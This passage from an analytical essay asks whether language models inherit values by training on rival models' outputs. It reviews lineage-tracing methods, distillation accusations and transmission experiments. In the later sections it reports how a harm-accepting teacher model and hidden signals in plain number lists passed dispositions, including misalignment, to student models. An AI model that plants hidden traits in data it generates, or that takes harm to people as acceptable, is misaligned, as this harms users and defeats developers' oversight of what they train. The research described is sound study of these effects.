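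Fukui attributes the matches to text that all four models learned from. That may well be right, but the experiment can't distinguish shared text from copying. Fukui chose models from four companies partly to reduce the chance of shared training data, but companies disclose too little about their data for anyone to know whether this worked.

The yes-or-no format is also a weakness. Two models that both get a question wrong must give the same wrong answer, so difficult questions produce matches whatever the models' history. Wrongly saying yes was 3.9 times as common among the shared mistakes as wrongly saying no, and 43.6% of the shared mistakes came from one question, whether a script had a religious use. Part of the pattern could come from a general habit of saying yes, which raters might encourage, and part from disagreement over what counts as religious use.

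A better marker would be rare in human writing and have thousands of possible values, so that a chance match is very unlikely. Ideally it would also survive later training, but researchers have little control over that.

### Ten models can be little more than one

If ten models from ten companies all lean the same way, they may not be ten independent pieces of evidence. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem. In the nineteenth century, Francis Galton pointed out that neighbouring peoples with the same marriage custom may have borrowed it from one another or inherited it from common ancestors, so each people is not a separate test of a theory about why the custom arises.

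Jäger (2026), in *Computational Typology*, shows how much difference accounting for shared ancestry can make in linguistics. Across 1,182 languages, those with more speakers tend to have more distinct sounds, with a correlation of 0.39 if we treat the languages as independent. When Jäger separated differences between language families from differences within them, the correlation was 0.58 between families but −0.07 within them. So languages with more speakers do not tend to have more sounds than their relatives do. The overall pattern comes from differences between families, which may differ for many other reasons.

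Some patterns remain after the correction. Languages that use prefixes also tend to put words like "in" and "on" before the noun. Across 422 languages, this correlation was 0.79 before the correction and 0.71 between families after it. Jäger could not tell whether it also held within families.

Suppose ten language-model assistants sold to banks all avoid talking about elections, while ten sold to video-game companies discuss them freely. If all ten bank assistants are modified versions of one freely available model that was already cautious, they count as only one case, rather than ten, of a bank assistant being cautious. They are therefore weaker evidence that selling to banks makes assistants cautious than ten independently developed assistants would be.

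A standard formula from survey statistics gives a rough idea of how many independent cases we really have. Suppose we average some measurement over *n* models, that each measurement has variance *σ*², and that every pair of models has correlation *r* because of shared history. The variance of the average is then

(*σ*²/*n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

An average over *m* independent models would have variance *σ*²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of cases:

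*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Ten models with *r* = 0.9 count as about 1.1 independent models (10/9.1). With *r* = 0.3, they count as about 2.7 (10/3.7). Adding more models hardly helps, because the equivalent number of independent models, *m*, can never exceed 1/*r*. Even a hundred models with *r* = 0.3 count as only about 3.3. Finding one model with an unrelated history is usually better than adding dozens of related ones.

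The formula assumes that every pair is equally correlated, which is never quite true. For a simple average, we can instead use the average correlation over all pairs. Suppose the ten models form two families of five, with a correlation of 0.9 inside each family and none between them. The average correlation is then 0.4, and *m* is about 2.2, close to the number of families.

A much worse mistake would be to use the similarity of the models' values as *r*. Convergent selection also makes values similar, so we would be treating the similarity we are trying to explain as proof of shared history. The estimate of *r* has to come from something else, such as neutral markers unrelated to values or records of what each model was trained on. The Hugging Face family trees can help, and researchers also try to identify a model's teachers from its outputs.

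### What each explanation predicts

Neutral markers are one kind of evidence. Hitchhiking, convergent selection and a shared source also predict different things about when and where a value appears, and about what happens when a developer tries to remove it.

| Evidence | Hitchhiking | Convergent selection | Shared source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral markers | Student shares the teacher's odd habits more than the baseline predicts | No more matches than the baseline | Matches among all users of the source, and the habits can be found in it |
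| Dependence on lineage | Value follows the teacher; students of other teachers lack it | Value appears in unrelated lineages under the same pressure | Value follows the text or rating norms |
| Timing | Teacher has it first; student gains it after training on the teacher's outputs | Appears after the pressure begins, in no fixed order among developers | Appears as soon as a model learns from the source |
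| Base and post-trained models | Appears at whichever stage used the teacher's outputs | Weak or absent in the base model, stronger after post-training | Already in the base model if the source is web text; later if the source is rating norms |
| Differences between markets | Persists even where nobody wants it | Varies with local law and customers | Varies with the language and origin of the text |
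| Effort to remove it | No loss of ratings or sales; stays away unless the developer reuses the teacher | Loses ratings or sales, or causes legal trouble; pressure brings it back | No loss of ratings or sales; may return if the developer reuses the source |
| Models trained without other models' outputs | Lack it | Have it if they face the same pressure | Have it if they use the same human source |

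The evidence will be mixed for a value that a developer copied on purpose. The markers and the timing will point to a teacher, but the developer will lose something by removing the value, because its customers wanted it too.

The last row describes the most direct test of copying. A research group could train a model on text from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and have people write all the example answers and do all the rating. If the model still developed the value, that would show the value can develop without other models' outputs. The test would be expensive, and it would not separate convergent selection from a shared source, because the model would be trained on the same old web pages as other models and its raters might have the same tastes as theirs. To separate those two, the group could train several versions with different raters and different bodies of text.

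Comparing base and post-trained models is much cheaper, and many developers publish both. But the results are harder to interpret now that the web contains so much model-written text. A political lean in a recent base model might come from human authors or from an earlier chatbot, so older base models are more useful for this comparison.

Timing is better at ruling out copying than at proving it. If a supposed student had the value before its teacher did, the teacher can't be the source. The teacher having it first is only weak evidence of copying, because both companies may have been responding to the same new law, one faster than the other. Release dates can also mislead, because a developer may use a model internally for months before releasing it.

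A value that persists where nobody wants it is harder to explain by selection. If an assistant sold only to hunters keeps lecturing them about the ethics of hunting, its developer presumably didn't add the lectures to please customers. The lectures might have come from a teacher model or from general web text, and a few neutral markers could help show which.

### How far should one clue move us?

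Sober uses a rule called the Law of Likelihood to compare explanations. Evidence favours one explanation over another if it was more probable under the first, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly. We multiply the odds we gave copying beforehand by that ratio to get the odds we should give it afterwards.

Suppose we want to know whether model B was trained on model A's outputs, and we initially put the chance at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. All the numbers in this example are invented.

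| Observation | Probability if B learned from A | Probability if it did not | Ratio | Chance of copying afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B refuses weapons advice, as A does | 0.99 | 0.95 | 1.04 | 20.7% |
| B uses A's rare phrase | 0.30 | 0.001 | 300 | 98.7% |
| B never uses A's rare phrase | 0.70 | 0.999 | 0.70 | 14.9% |

The shared refusal barely changes the odds that B copied A, because B would almost certainly refuse even if it had no connection to A. The rare phrase raises those odds enormously. A student of A would pick up the phrase only 30% of the time, but a model with no connection to A would almost never use it.

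A missing phrase is weak evidence against copying, because B's developer could have filtered it out of the training data, or later post-training could have removed it. If student models kept the phrase 95% of the time, its absence would cut the chance of copying from 20% to about 1%. If they kept it only 30% of the time, the chance would fall only to 15%.

The result depends heavily on the figure of 0.001, which is easy to get wrong. It has to cover every way B could have got the phrase without learning from A, including from a human-written dataset that both developers bought. If that possibility raised the figure to 0.05, the ratio would drop from 300 to 6 and the chance of copying would be 60%. Both models could also have learned the phrase from a third model, which would be a kind of copying, but not from A.

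Searching for matches after the fact can also turn up accidental ones. If a researcher checks a thousand phrases, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of matching by accident, there is a 63% chance of at least one accidental match. Reporting only that match would make it look as if one model had learned from the other, even if they were unrelated. It would be better to choose the phrases in advance, or to run the same search on pairs of models known to have no connection and count the matches.

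We also can't multiply the ratios for several phrases unless each phrase is separate evidence. A model may have acquired five phrases together from the same set of refusal templates, and counting them as five pieces of evidence would be Galton's problem again.

Even an overwhelming ratio would show only that B learned something from A. B's developer may have used A's outputs only for programming exercises, and B's politics may have come from the developer's own raters. To connect the copying with the value, we would want to train one student model on A's outputs and another on equally good outputs from a source without the value. If the value appears only in the first student, A's outputs can transmit it. Whether they transmitted it to B would still depend on how B's developer used them.

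### What would have to be shown

Evidence for hitchhiking would need to show that a teacher's outputs reached the student, that the student got the value from them, that the developer used them for some other benefit, and that the value itself brought no advantage. If the last point isn't shown, the developer might have been imitating the teacher on purpose.

Lee and Coop (2019), in *Population genomics perspectives on convergent adaptation*, name two main conditions for convergent adaptation: the trait must be adaptive, and the changes in different populations must be independent. They also warn that a surprising similarity need not be adaptive, because organisms may develop in ways that leave them few alternatives. For models, the value would have to bring an advantage with raters, buyers or regulators in each lineage, and at least two lineages would have to acquire it neither from each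 other nor from a common source. A persuasive story about why customers would like the value is not enough to show such an advantage, and neither are strong sales, since a model with the value may sell well because it is good at programming.

Showing that a value gives a model no advantage is especially hard. Suppose raters compare 10,000 pairs of answers, one with the value and one without, and prefer each version exactly half the time. The margin of error is about one percentage point, so the experiment might have missed a slight preference, which training can build up over many rounds. Researchers could reasonably say that any advantage is below a certain size, but not that it is zero. They would also have to repeat the exercise for buyers and regulators.

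Sometimes it will make more sense to answer with a proportion than to choose between copying and convergence. Lee and Coop suggest measuring how much of selection's work two populations share. In their model, the work needed to take a variant from a starting frequency *x* to 100% is proportional to −log *x*, so most of it happens while the variant is rare. Suppose selection raises a variant from 1 in 1,000 to 100% in one population. Migrants then bring it into a second population at a frequency of 10%, and selection raises it to 100% there too. The shared proportion is log(1/1,000) / (log(1/1,000) + log(1/10)), or 75%. The second population did adapt under its own pressures, but migration let it start with the variant at 100 times the frequency.

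The same could easily happen with models. A developer might unintentionally copy mild political caution from a teacher model's answers, find that its business customers like it, and train the model to be more cautious. The caution would have come from copying, but selection would explain why the developer kept and strengthened it. The 75% figure would not apply here, because there is no agreed way to measure how much training shapes a value. But researchers could measure the caution after each stage of training to see how much was there before the developer started rewarding it.

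## Which models have learned from which?

Before we attribute a shared value to copying, we need to know which models were trained on which other models' outputs. Sometimes the developer tells us. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published six small models that it had trained on the outputs of R1, its reasoning model (one that writes out long working before it answers). Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026) give other examples in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*. The open model OLMo 2 learned partly from responses by OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the instruction data for Dream-7B included responses from both GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

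Most commercial developers disclose much less. The evidence about their models comes from accusations by rivals and governments, and from clues in what the models write.

### The accusations

Three American companies complained about distillation in February 2026. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* reports that Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using over 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Some of the prompts were requests for Claude to write the step-by-step reasoning that might have led to a given answer. Developers need this kind of data to train reasoning models. In a letter dated 12 February, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American work. Google described a campaign that used over 100,000 prompts to try to reproduce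 Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English.

In September the US government joined in. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory by three security agencies, accuses six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens since at least late 2024. (A token is a word or piece of a word, the unit in which models read and write.) The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. They give the most detail on five of them:

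| Company | Teachers, according to the agencies | Models it improved | What the company sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Claude, Gemini, GPT, Grok | R1, V3 | Legal work, question answering, multi-step tasks with tools, coaching, creative and professional writing |
| Moonshot AI | Claude, Gemini, GPT, Grok | Kimi-K2, Kimi-K3 | Software engineering, maths |
| Alibaba | Claude, GPT | Qwen | Software engineering, customer-service dialogue, image and character creation |
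| MiniMax | Claude, Gemini | M2 | Step-by-step reasoning, software engineering |
| StepFun | Claude, GPT | Step 4 | Coding, multi-step tasks with tools |

The sixth company is Z.AI, which the agencies accuse of distilling billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus.

These accounts come from American companies that compete with the firms they accuse, and the best evidence is in the accusers' own server logs. Anthropic, for instance, says it traced accounts to specific researchers using the data attached to their requests, but outsiders can't check this. We also can't tell from the number of exchanges how much of the text a developer kept, or which model it was used to train.

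The advisory's dates are also inconsistent. It puts DeepSeek's distillation for R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but its list of teachers includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. R1 came out in early 2025, before most of the models on the list existed. Perhaps the agencies mean the updated versions of R1 and V3 that DeepSeek released later that year, but the original R1 can't have learned from all the models listed.

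If the accusations are broadly right, most of this copying targeted skills, as hitchhiking requires. Customer-service dialogue, coaching and character creation in the table fit less well because they are partly matters of manner. A developer who collects them may well want the teacher's politeness or caution, which would be imitation.

OpenAI's letter also says Chinese developers now combine model-written data with preference optimisation, in which training favours the better-rated of several answers. This matters for values because, if a teacher model supplies the ratings, the student learns what the teacher prefers as well as how it writes. The passages Computer Weekly quotes from the letter don't say who or what does the rating.

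### Treating words as genes

Researchers without access to a developer's records have to infer a model's ancestry from what it writes. *PhyloLM* (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2024) does this with a method borrowed from population genetics. It treats a context, meaning the beginning of a text, as a gene, and the token that comes next as an allele, one of the variants a gene can have. For example, one model might usually follow "I" with "like" and another with "prefer". Repeated sampling gives the frequency of each continuation, which corresponds to the frequency of an allele in a population.

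The similarity between two models is then

S(P₁, P₂) = Σ P₁(*a*|*g*) P₂(*a*|*g*) / √( Σ P₁(*a*|*g*)² × Σ P₂(*a*|*g*)² )

where P₁(*a*|*g*) is how often the first model continues context *g* with token *a*, and each sum runs over all the contexts and tokens. The result is 1 if the models have identical frequencies and 0 if they never produce the same token. Taking −log S turns it into a distance.

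Suppose there is one context, "I", and only two possible tokens. Model A continues with "like" 80% of the time and "prefer" 20%. Model B splits 60/40 and model C 10/90. For A and B, the top of the fraction is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56, and the bottom is √(0.68 × 0.52) ≈ 0.595, so their similarity is about 0.94 and their distance is 0.06. A and C have a similarity of 0.35 and a distance of 1.06.

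The choice of contexts matters a lot. A context is useless if almost every model completes it the same way, as with "May the force be with", or if no two models ever agree on it. Yax and colleagues used fragments of maths and programming text, each 20 to 100 characters long. They found that 128 contexts with 32 samples each gave a reasonable balance between precision and the amount of sampling required.

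To turn a table of distances into a tree, they used neighbour joining, a standard method in genetics. Simply pairing the two closest models would go wrong when some models have changed much more than others. Imagine that A and B share a parent, and C and D share another. B and D have had heavy further training, while A and C have barely changed. The distances might be:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
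| **A** | – | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| **B** | 5 | – | 6 | 9 |
| **C** | 3 | 6 | – | 5 |
| **D** | 6 | 9 | 5 | – |

A and C are the closest pair, but they aren't siblings. Neighbour joining corrects for this by calculating, for every pair among *n* models,

Q(*i*, *j*) = (*n* − 2) *d*(*i*, *j*) − *R*(*i*) − *R*(*j*)

where *d* is the distance between the two models and *R* is the sum of a model's distances to all the others. Here *R* is 14 for A and C, and 20 for B and D. Q is −24 for A with B and for C with D, and −22 for every other pair. The procedure joins a pair with the lowest Q, in this case true siblings, replaces it with a single new point, and repeats until it has a full tree.

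The method recovered the true family tree of five descendants of the open model Mistral 7B, whose history is public, when it used maths contexts. With programming contexts, it got the branches right but misplaced the root. It also mostly grouped 111 open and 45 closed models into their known families.

OPT, Pythia and a version of Falcon were exceptions. Different organisations developed them separately, but they were mixed together in the tree. All three had learned from versions of Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, and this shared source made them look related.

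The distances also predicted models' scores on standard benchmarks, accounting for about half of the variation. Yax and colleagues count this as a success, and it is useful for estimating ability with little compute. But it also suggests that two strong models may look related partly because they are both strong, which is a slight problem for tracing ancestry.

### Whole answers and single words

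Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLM DNA*, compare whole answers instead of the next token. They gave 600 prompts to each of 305 models from 153 organisations and converted every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They joined each model's 600 embeddings into one very long list, then multiplied it by a matrix of random numbers to get a much shorter list, the model's "DNA". A well-known mathematical result guarantees that this kind of random projection roughly preserves the distances between a limited set of points.

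They tested the method on 83 pairs of models that Hugging Face records as related and 83 pairs picked at random. A classifier trained on most of the pairs scored up to 0.992 on the rest, compared with 0.788 for a version based on PhyloLM. The score is the chance that the classifier ranks a related pair above an unrelated one. The result is impressive, but the test was fairly easy because two models picked at random from 305 will usually differ in size, age and purpose. Almost any sensible measure of likeness can tell such a pair from a model and a fine-tuned version of it. Telling a model trained on Claude's outputs from one that merely behaves like Claude is much harder.

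Prompts made of random words worked about as well as real questions. This helps researchers who study values, because they can estimate how closely models are related without asking about anything a customer or regulator would care about.

In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) gave 165 models ten trivial requests in four languages. Each called for a one-word answer, such as a random number between 1 and 100, a favourite colour or the result of a coin flip. Models are very bad at choosing at random, and each has its own biases. For the random number, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time in English, Claude Sonnet 5 mostly gave 47, and Llama 3.3 favoured 53. The study cost $34.44.

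These habits are close to the neutral markers that a test for copying needs, because customers don't choose an assistant for its favourite number. Bruckner compared the models' distributions of answers and guessed that each model belonged to the same family as its nearest neighbour. He was right 59.5% of the time, against 18.4% by chance. A match across forty sets of answers is far better evidence than two models both often choosing 42, since that number is a famous joke that models could easily pick up from human text.

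The method sometimes gets ancestry wrong. One of Nvidia's models, a documented descendant of Llama 3.3, was closer to Qwen models than to any Llama. Bruckner concludes that heavy post-training can overwrite the signs of ancestry. The later training may also have used text from Qwen models, in which case the fingerprint reflects the source of that text rather than the model's Llama ancestry. Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own model, was as close to a Qwen model as two samples from a single model usually are to each other. Bruckner doesn't allege fraud based on such matches, because they can have innocent explanations.

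A model's nearest neighbour can be a useful clue to its origin even when the overall tree is nearly worthless. When he cut his tree into 19 groups, one for each family label, the groups matched the families with a score of 0.023, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was low partly because one label covered unrelated vendors.

### Parent or child?

Similarity between two models is the same in both directions, so no method based on it can show which model came first. Release dates help, but only if they are accurate.

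Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, found an asymmetry they could use to tell parent models from their children. Fine-tuning a model, meaning training it further on a particular task, makes examples from that task more probable under the model. A child that starts from the parent's weights inherits the increase. Suppose a developer trains a base model on maths to produce a parent, then trains the parent on translation to produce a child. Only translation improves from parent to child, while both maths and translation improve from base model to child. In the reverse direction, from child to parent, translation gets worse.

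They built a score that is high only in the first of these situations. For each ordered pair of models, they measure how much the average log-probability of each task's examples changes from the supposed parent to the supposed child, and calculate

score = largest gain − max(second-largest gain, size of the largest loss)

If translation examples gain 0.4 from the true parent to the child and maths examples don't change, the score is 0.4. If maths gains 0.6 and translation gains 0.4 from the base model to the child, the score is 0.2. From the child back to the true parent, translation loses 0.4 and nothing gains, so the score is −0.4. A program then finds the tree with the highest total score.

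Ogawa and colleagues tested this on 25 small trees they had made themselves. The method found the right parent 74% of the time with the actual training examples and 56% of the time with other examples of the same tasks. Random guessing would be right about 17% of the time on most of the trees, and guessing that every model came straight from the base model would be right 32% of the time. A method based on plain similarity reached 51% with the other examples when it was given the root.

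The researchers gave their method the root and a complete list of possible tasks, and assumed that no intermediate models were missing. An outsider studying commercial models has none of this. More importantly, the method traces copied weights. A student model trained on a rival's answers starts from its own weights, so these trees wouldn't show the teacher as its parent.

### Naming the teacher

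To find a teacher, it helps to have the student's earlier self. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, collect answers from several candidate teachers and measure how well the student predicts each one's text. They do the same with an earlier version of the student, then look for the candidate whose text has become easier to predict by the largest amount:

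gain = ℓ(earlier version) − ℓ(student)

Here ℓ is the average loss per token, which is lower when a model predicts a text better.

The subtraction matters because some writing is easy for any model to predict. Suppose teacher A's answers have a loss of 1.20 under the earlier version and 1.10 under the student, while teacher B's go from 0.80 to 0.79. The student predicts B's text better, but its predictions of A's text have improved ten times as much. Without the subtraction, the researchers did no better than guessing for one teacher and failed completely for two others.

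The method almost always identified the right teacher. The researchers trained 19 students on known teachers, and it picked the correct one out of four every time. As few as 32 training examples were enough to identify one small student's teacher. The method also picked R1 out of ten candidates for seven public models trained on R1's outputs. If a few dozen examples can leave a recognisable trace, millions of exchanges certainly could.

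Several things break the method, though:

- **Hidden reasoning.** When the researchers used only R1's final answers and left out its reasoning, accuracy on the public models fell to zero. OpenAI's o1 doesn't reveal its original reasoning, so the method is likely to miss its students.
- **Unusual instructions.** A special prompt that changed the teacher's style cut accuracy from 100% to 50%. Showing each candidate a few of the student's answers first brought it back up to 75%.
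- **A poor earlier version.** For one teacher, accuracy went from 100% to zero when the researchers compared an instruction-tuned student with a base model.

Picking the most likely teacher from a list is also much easier than telling whether the list contains the teacher at all. For that, the researchers need a threshold for how far ahead the leading candidate must be. The threshold that worked best on their own students was right 85.5% of the time on those students, but only 53.6% of the time on the public models, where random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Resetting the threshold using similar models recovered most of the lost accuracy. So an investigator needs some confirmed students of a teacher to judge a suspected one reliably.

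Jang and colleagues deal with two of these difficulties. An outsider often can't get a version of the student from before it learned from the teacher, and the student may have had a lot of further training since. Their method, SCOUT, needs only ordinary text. It replaces each word with its part of speech, so that "the cat sleeps" and "a bank failed" both become article, noun, verb. Then it counts sequences of three to five labels and compares the student's counts with each candidate's. As a null baseline, it also checks how close the other candidates are to that candidate, because a model with a bland style resembles all the others. When no candidate stands out, the method can return no match.

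SCOUT was tested on twelve public models that other groups had made from R1's students, mostly by further training with rewards. It identified R1 as the teacher of all twelve, both on maths questions and in ordinary conversation. Rawat and colleagues' method also identified R1 for all twelve on maths when it could use the version from before the distillation, but for three when it used a version that had already learned from R1. On conversation, it identified R1 for between zero and four models, even with the version from before the distillation.

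So a teacher's sentence patterns can survive a lot of later training. But all twelve models come from two parents and one teacher, so they aren't independent cases (Galton's problem again), and the result is closer to two successes than to twelve. Jang and colleagues also found that adding close relatives of the teacher to the list made it much harder to identify the exact teacher. This limits the method, because companies release a new version every few months. Further training can also erase the signal, so failing to find a teacher doesn't show that there wasn't one.

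### Three suspected cases

Rawat and colleagues applied their method to three models whose teachers are unknown. The strongest result is for QwQ-32B, one of Alibaba's reasoning models. It had moved far more towards R1 than towards any other candidate teacher, compared with a preview version from November 2024. R1 came out in January 2025 and QwQ-32B in March, which is consistent with QwQ-32B having learned from R1.

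The leading candidate teachers for R1 included o1 and the QwQ preview. The outputs of o1 contain characters outside the basic English set more often than other models' outputs do, which gave the researchers a second clue. They measured how much better a model predicts o1's text when these characters are left in than when plain codes replace them. Known students of o1 had gaps of 0.057 to 0.073, while models with no suspected link had gaps of at most 0.037.

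R1's gap was 0.937, about thirteen times the gap in any known student of o1. A gap that large probably doesn't come from learning from o1 alone. R1 was compared with a much older and smaller DeepSeek model, and it may simply be better at handling odd characters in general.

The third case was GPT-OSS, which OpenAI released with open weights. R1 and the QwQ preview ranked as its most likely teachers, which would reverse the usual accusation about who copied whom. But there was no suitable earlier version of GPT-OSS, so the researchers had to use GPT-2 XL, a much older model. They also point out that R1 and QwQ may themselves have learned from o1, which is a plausible teacher for GPT-OSS. They call all three results preliminary. One of the researchers works at OpenAI, and the company helped fund the research, which matters because its competitor DeepSeek is among the suspects.

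### Similar because related, or related because similar?

All the methods that infer ancestry from models' outputs start by measuring some kind of similarity between those outputs. If a researcher built a family tree from models' answers to political questions, close relatives in the tree would have similar politics because of how the tree was built, so we could not use the tree to find out whether politics spreads by copying.

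LLM DNA shows how easily the reasoning can become circular. Its classifier sometimes calls two models related when Hugging Face has no record of a link, and Wu and colleagues suggest that these may be undocumented relatives. Some could be, and a few cases have other evidence to support them. Vicuna, for example, sits among the Llama models in their map and, according to its documentation, was derived from a Llama model. Without such evidence, we can't tell an undocumented relative from a classifier error. If every false positive can count as a new relative, it is hard to see what would count against the method.

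Evidence of ancestry therefore has to come from features other than the values under test, such as favourite numbers, sentence patterns and continuations of maths text. This removes the most obvious circularity, but models could still converge on those features independently. Raters who like tidy lists, for example, could push several developers' models towards the same sentence patterns. Wu and colleagues' tree follows the progress of models from 2023 to 2025, as a true family tree would, but a tree of unrelated models that had all improved in similar ways might do the same.

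The null baseline for these features has to come from models we know are unrelated, and such models are getting scarce. Rawat and colleagues mostly chose students and teachers from different American companies, reasoning that legal restrictions limit training on one another's outputs, but they admit they are less sure about Qwen. If supposedly unrelated models have learned from each other, the baseline will be too high and real copying will look normal. Models from before ChatGPT are safer, but they are so much weaker that they may differ from modern models for reasons other than copying.

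A tree is also the wrong shape for much of this history. Neighbour joining produces a tree from any table of distances, even when the models had several teachers. If the agencies are right about Moonshot, Kimi learned from at least four American model families. Jang and colleagues found that Dream-7B moved towards both of its documented teachers. Keeping the whole table of distances makes more sense than forcing each model onto one branch.

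Researchers could then compare a table of the models' distances in neutral markers with a table of their distances in values. The Mantel test checks whether two such tables match better than they do after the model names are shuffled. Wu and colleagues used it to compare distances from two separate sets of questions and found a correlation of 0.78. A strong match between markers and values would suggest that related models have similar values, and a weak one would count against copying as the main explanation.

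Even a strong match would be confounded, because models from the same country often have related training histories and also face the same regulators and similar customers. The most useful models for separating these influences are those built from one country's models but sold in another. For example, the American company Deep Cogito built Cogito v2.1 from DeepSeek's V3, and its three nearest neighbours in Bruckner's data are all DeepSeek models. If Cogito's values are also closest to DeepSeek's, its American market can't easily explain that. If they are closer to those of American models, the cause could be the market or further training on American models' answers.

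## Does training on another model's answers pass on its values?

Even if a developer trained its model on a rival's answers, the model may not have picked up the rival's values. Researchers can test whether teacher models pass on values along with skills by building two teachers that differ in one value and little else, training a student model on each teacher's answers, and comparing the students.

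### Two teachers with the same skills

Tang and Yen (2026) ran the most direct experiment of this kind in *Imprinting*. They trained a harm-avoiding and a harm-accepting version of each of two open models, Qwen3-32B and Mistral Small, using 22 unfinished sentences with two possible endings each. One sentence was about a change with a two percent chance of injuring someone. The harm-avoiding versions learned to hold the change back until the risk was gone, while the harm-accepting versions learned to treat two percent as low enough.

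ManagerBench is a test that puts a model in charge of an operation and makes it choose between its objective and avoiding a stated risk to people. On this test, the harm-avoiding version of Qwen3 avoided the harm in 56.3% of scenarios and the harm-accepting version in 24.9%. For Mistral Small, the figures were 48.0% and 21.2%. The two versions of each model scored about the same on tests of knowledge and reasoning.

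The teachers then answered science and maths questions. Tang and Yen kept only the questions that every version of a teacher could answer correctly, and trained three smaller models on the answers. Students of the two opposed teachers therefore studied the same questions with correct answers to all of them, and the data contained no harmful requests or refusals. Afterwards, the student of the harm-avoiding teacher avoided harm more often than the student of the harm-accepting one in all six pairings, by these amounts:

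| | Qwen3 teachers | Mistral teachers |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between the teachers | 31.4 points | 26.8 points |
| Difference between Qwen2.5-7B students | 27.7 | 13.6 |
| Difference between Ministral-8B students | 15.2 | 6.0 |
| Difference between Granite-4.1-8B students | 23.5 | 0.3 |

Half to nine tenths of the difference between the Qwen3 teachers reappeared in their students. The Mistral teachers had a weaker effect. They differed slightly less from each other, but that explains only a little of the weaker effect, and Tang and Yen did not find what caused the rest. The Qwen3 result does not seem to be a fluke of one training run. Tang and Yen retrained the Qwen2.5 and Granite students twice with different random settings, and the difference was never below 16.7 points.

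The Qwen2.5-7B students also learned the skill. Their score on unseen science questions rose from 37% to between 56% and 58%, whichever of the two Qwen3 teachers they learned from. So the skill did not require the value, which is a condition for hitchhiking. Granite's score rose by only about four points, which could be chance, yet the two Granite students ended up 23.5 points apart in harm avoidance. A student can apparently take on a teacher's disposition while gaining little of the skill.

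Two of the three students of the harm-accepting Qwen3 teacher avoided harm more often after training than before. One of them, Ministral, had avoided harm only 14.0% of the time before training, well below even that teacher's 24.9%, so imitating the teacher should have made it more careful, and its rate rose to 18.9%.

The students of the harm-avoiding Qwen3 teacher also gave up the practical option more often in ManagerBench's control scenarios, where only property is at risk, so the shift extended beyond concern for people. The students did not differ consistently in how often they complied with openly harmful requests, but the teachers had hardly differed on that either, so there was little difference to pass on.

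### What the answers had in common with their author

A person reading the two sets of answers would struggle to tell them apart. Tang and Yen looked for positions where the two teachers, given the same preceding text, were most likely to produce different words. These made up about 2% of the text, and many were ordinary words such as "how", "rather" and "hold". When the researchers left those positions out of training, the difference between the Granite students fell from 23.5 points to 9.5, and the difference between the Qwen2.5 students fell from 27.7 to 19.6. Leaving out the same number of random positions did not have this effect. Science scores hardly changed in either case.

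This is encouraging for a developer who wants the skill without the value, but the method needs two opposed versions of the teacher to find the positions, and a developer who copies a rival's commercial model has only one version.

Rewording the teachers' answers did not stop them from passing on values. Tang and Yen had each of the three small models paraphrase the Qwen3 teachers' answers, and the harm-avoiding teacher's students were still more harm-avoiding than the other students in all nine combinations of rewriter and student. The rewriter could also influence the students' values. When Ministral, the least harm-avoiding of the three, paraphrased the answers, all the Qwen2.5 students ended up 10 to 27 points less harm-avoiding than before training, including those trained on the harm-avoiding teacher's answers.

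### Learning from numbers alone

Worked answers contain words, so a careful enough reader could perhaps find the value in them. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) removed that possibility in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, the *Nature* paper that established subliminal learning. They gave a model a system prompt such as "You love owls" and asked it to continue lists of numbers. A filter discarded every reply that was not a plain list of numbers in the requested format. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining lists and asked it for its favourite animal.

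GPT-4.1 nano named the owl about 12% of the time before this training and over 60% afterwards. A control student, trained on numbers the model wrote without the owl prompt, did not shift in this way. The same kind of training also passed on misalignment, a tendency to give harmful or malicious answers. Traits passed through code and written reasoning as well as numbers.

But the effect was reliable only when the teacher and student came from the same base model, and it mostly failed when their weights had started from different random values. It is therefore less likely to occur when a company trains on a rival's answers, because the company normally starts from its own weights.

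### Why a shared start helps

A short calculation explains why the starting point matters. Suppose the teacher and student both begin with weights *θ*₀, and further training then changes the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. Its outputs on the training prompts change by roughly *J*Δ, where *J* is the matrix of derivatives: it gives the change in each output per unit change in each weight. The student tries to match the new outputs. If it minimises half the squared difference, its first training step, with step size *η*, changes its weights by

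*δ* = *η* *J*ᵀ*J*Δ

The inner product of this change with the teacher's change is positive if the two point in broadly the same direction:

Δᵀ*δ* = *η* Δᵀ*J*ᵀ*J*Δ = *η* ‖*J*Δ‖² ≥ 0

The right-hand side is a squared length, so it can't be negative. Imitation therefore never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the prompts are about. If Δ was a small training step towards liking owls, it points down the slope of the owl objective, so the student's step also moves down that slope or, at worst, stays level.

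For example, a model might have two weights, *a* and *b*, both starting at zero. Its answers about numbers depend on *a* + 2*b*, and its liking for owls depends on *a* alone. The teacher's owl training raises *a* by 0.1, which also raises its number output by 0.1. A student that imitates only the number output, with a step size of 0.1, raises *a* by 0.01 and *b* by 0.02, so its liking for owls increases even though nobody trained it on owls.

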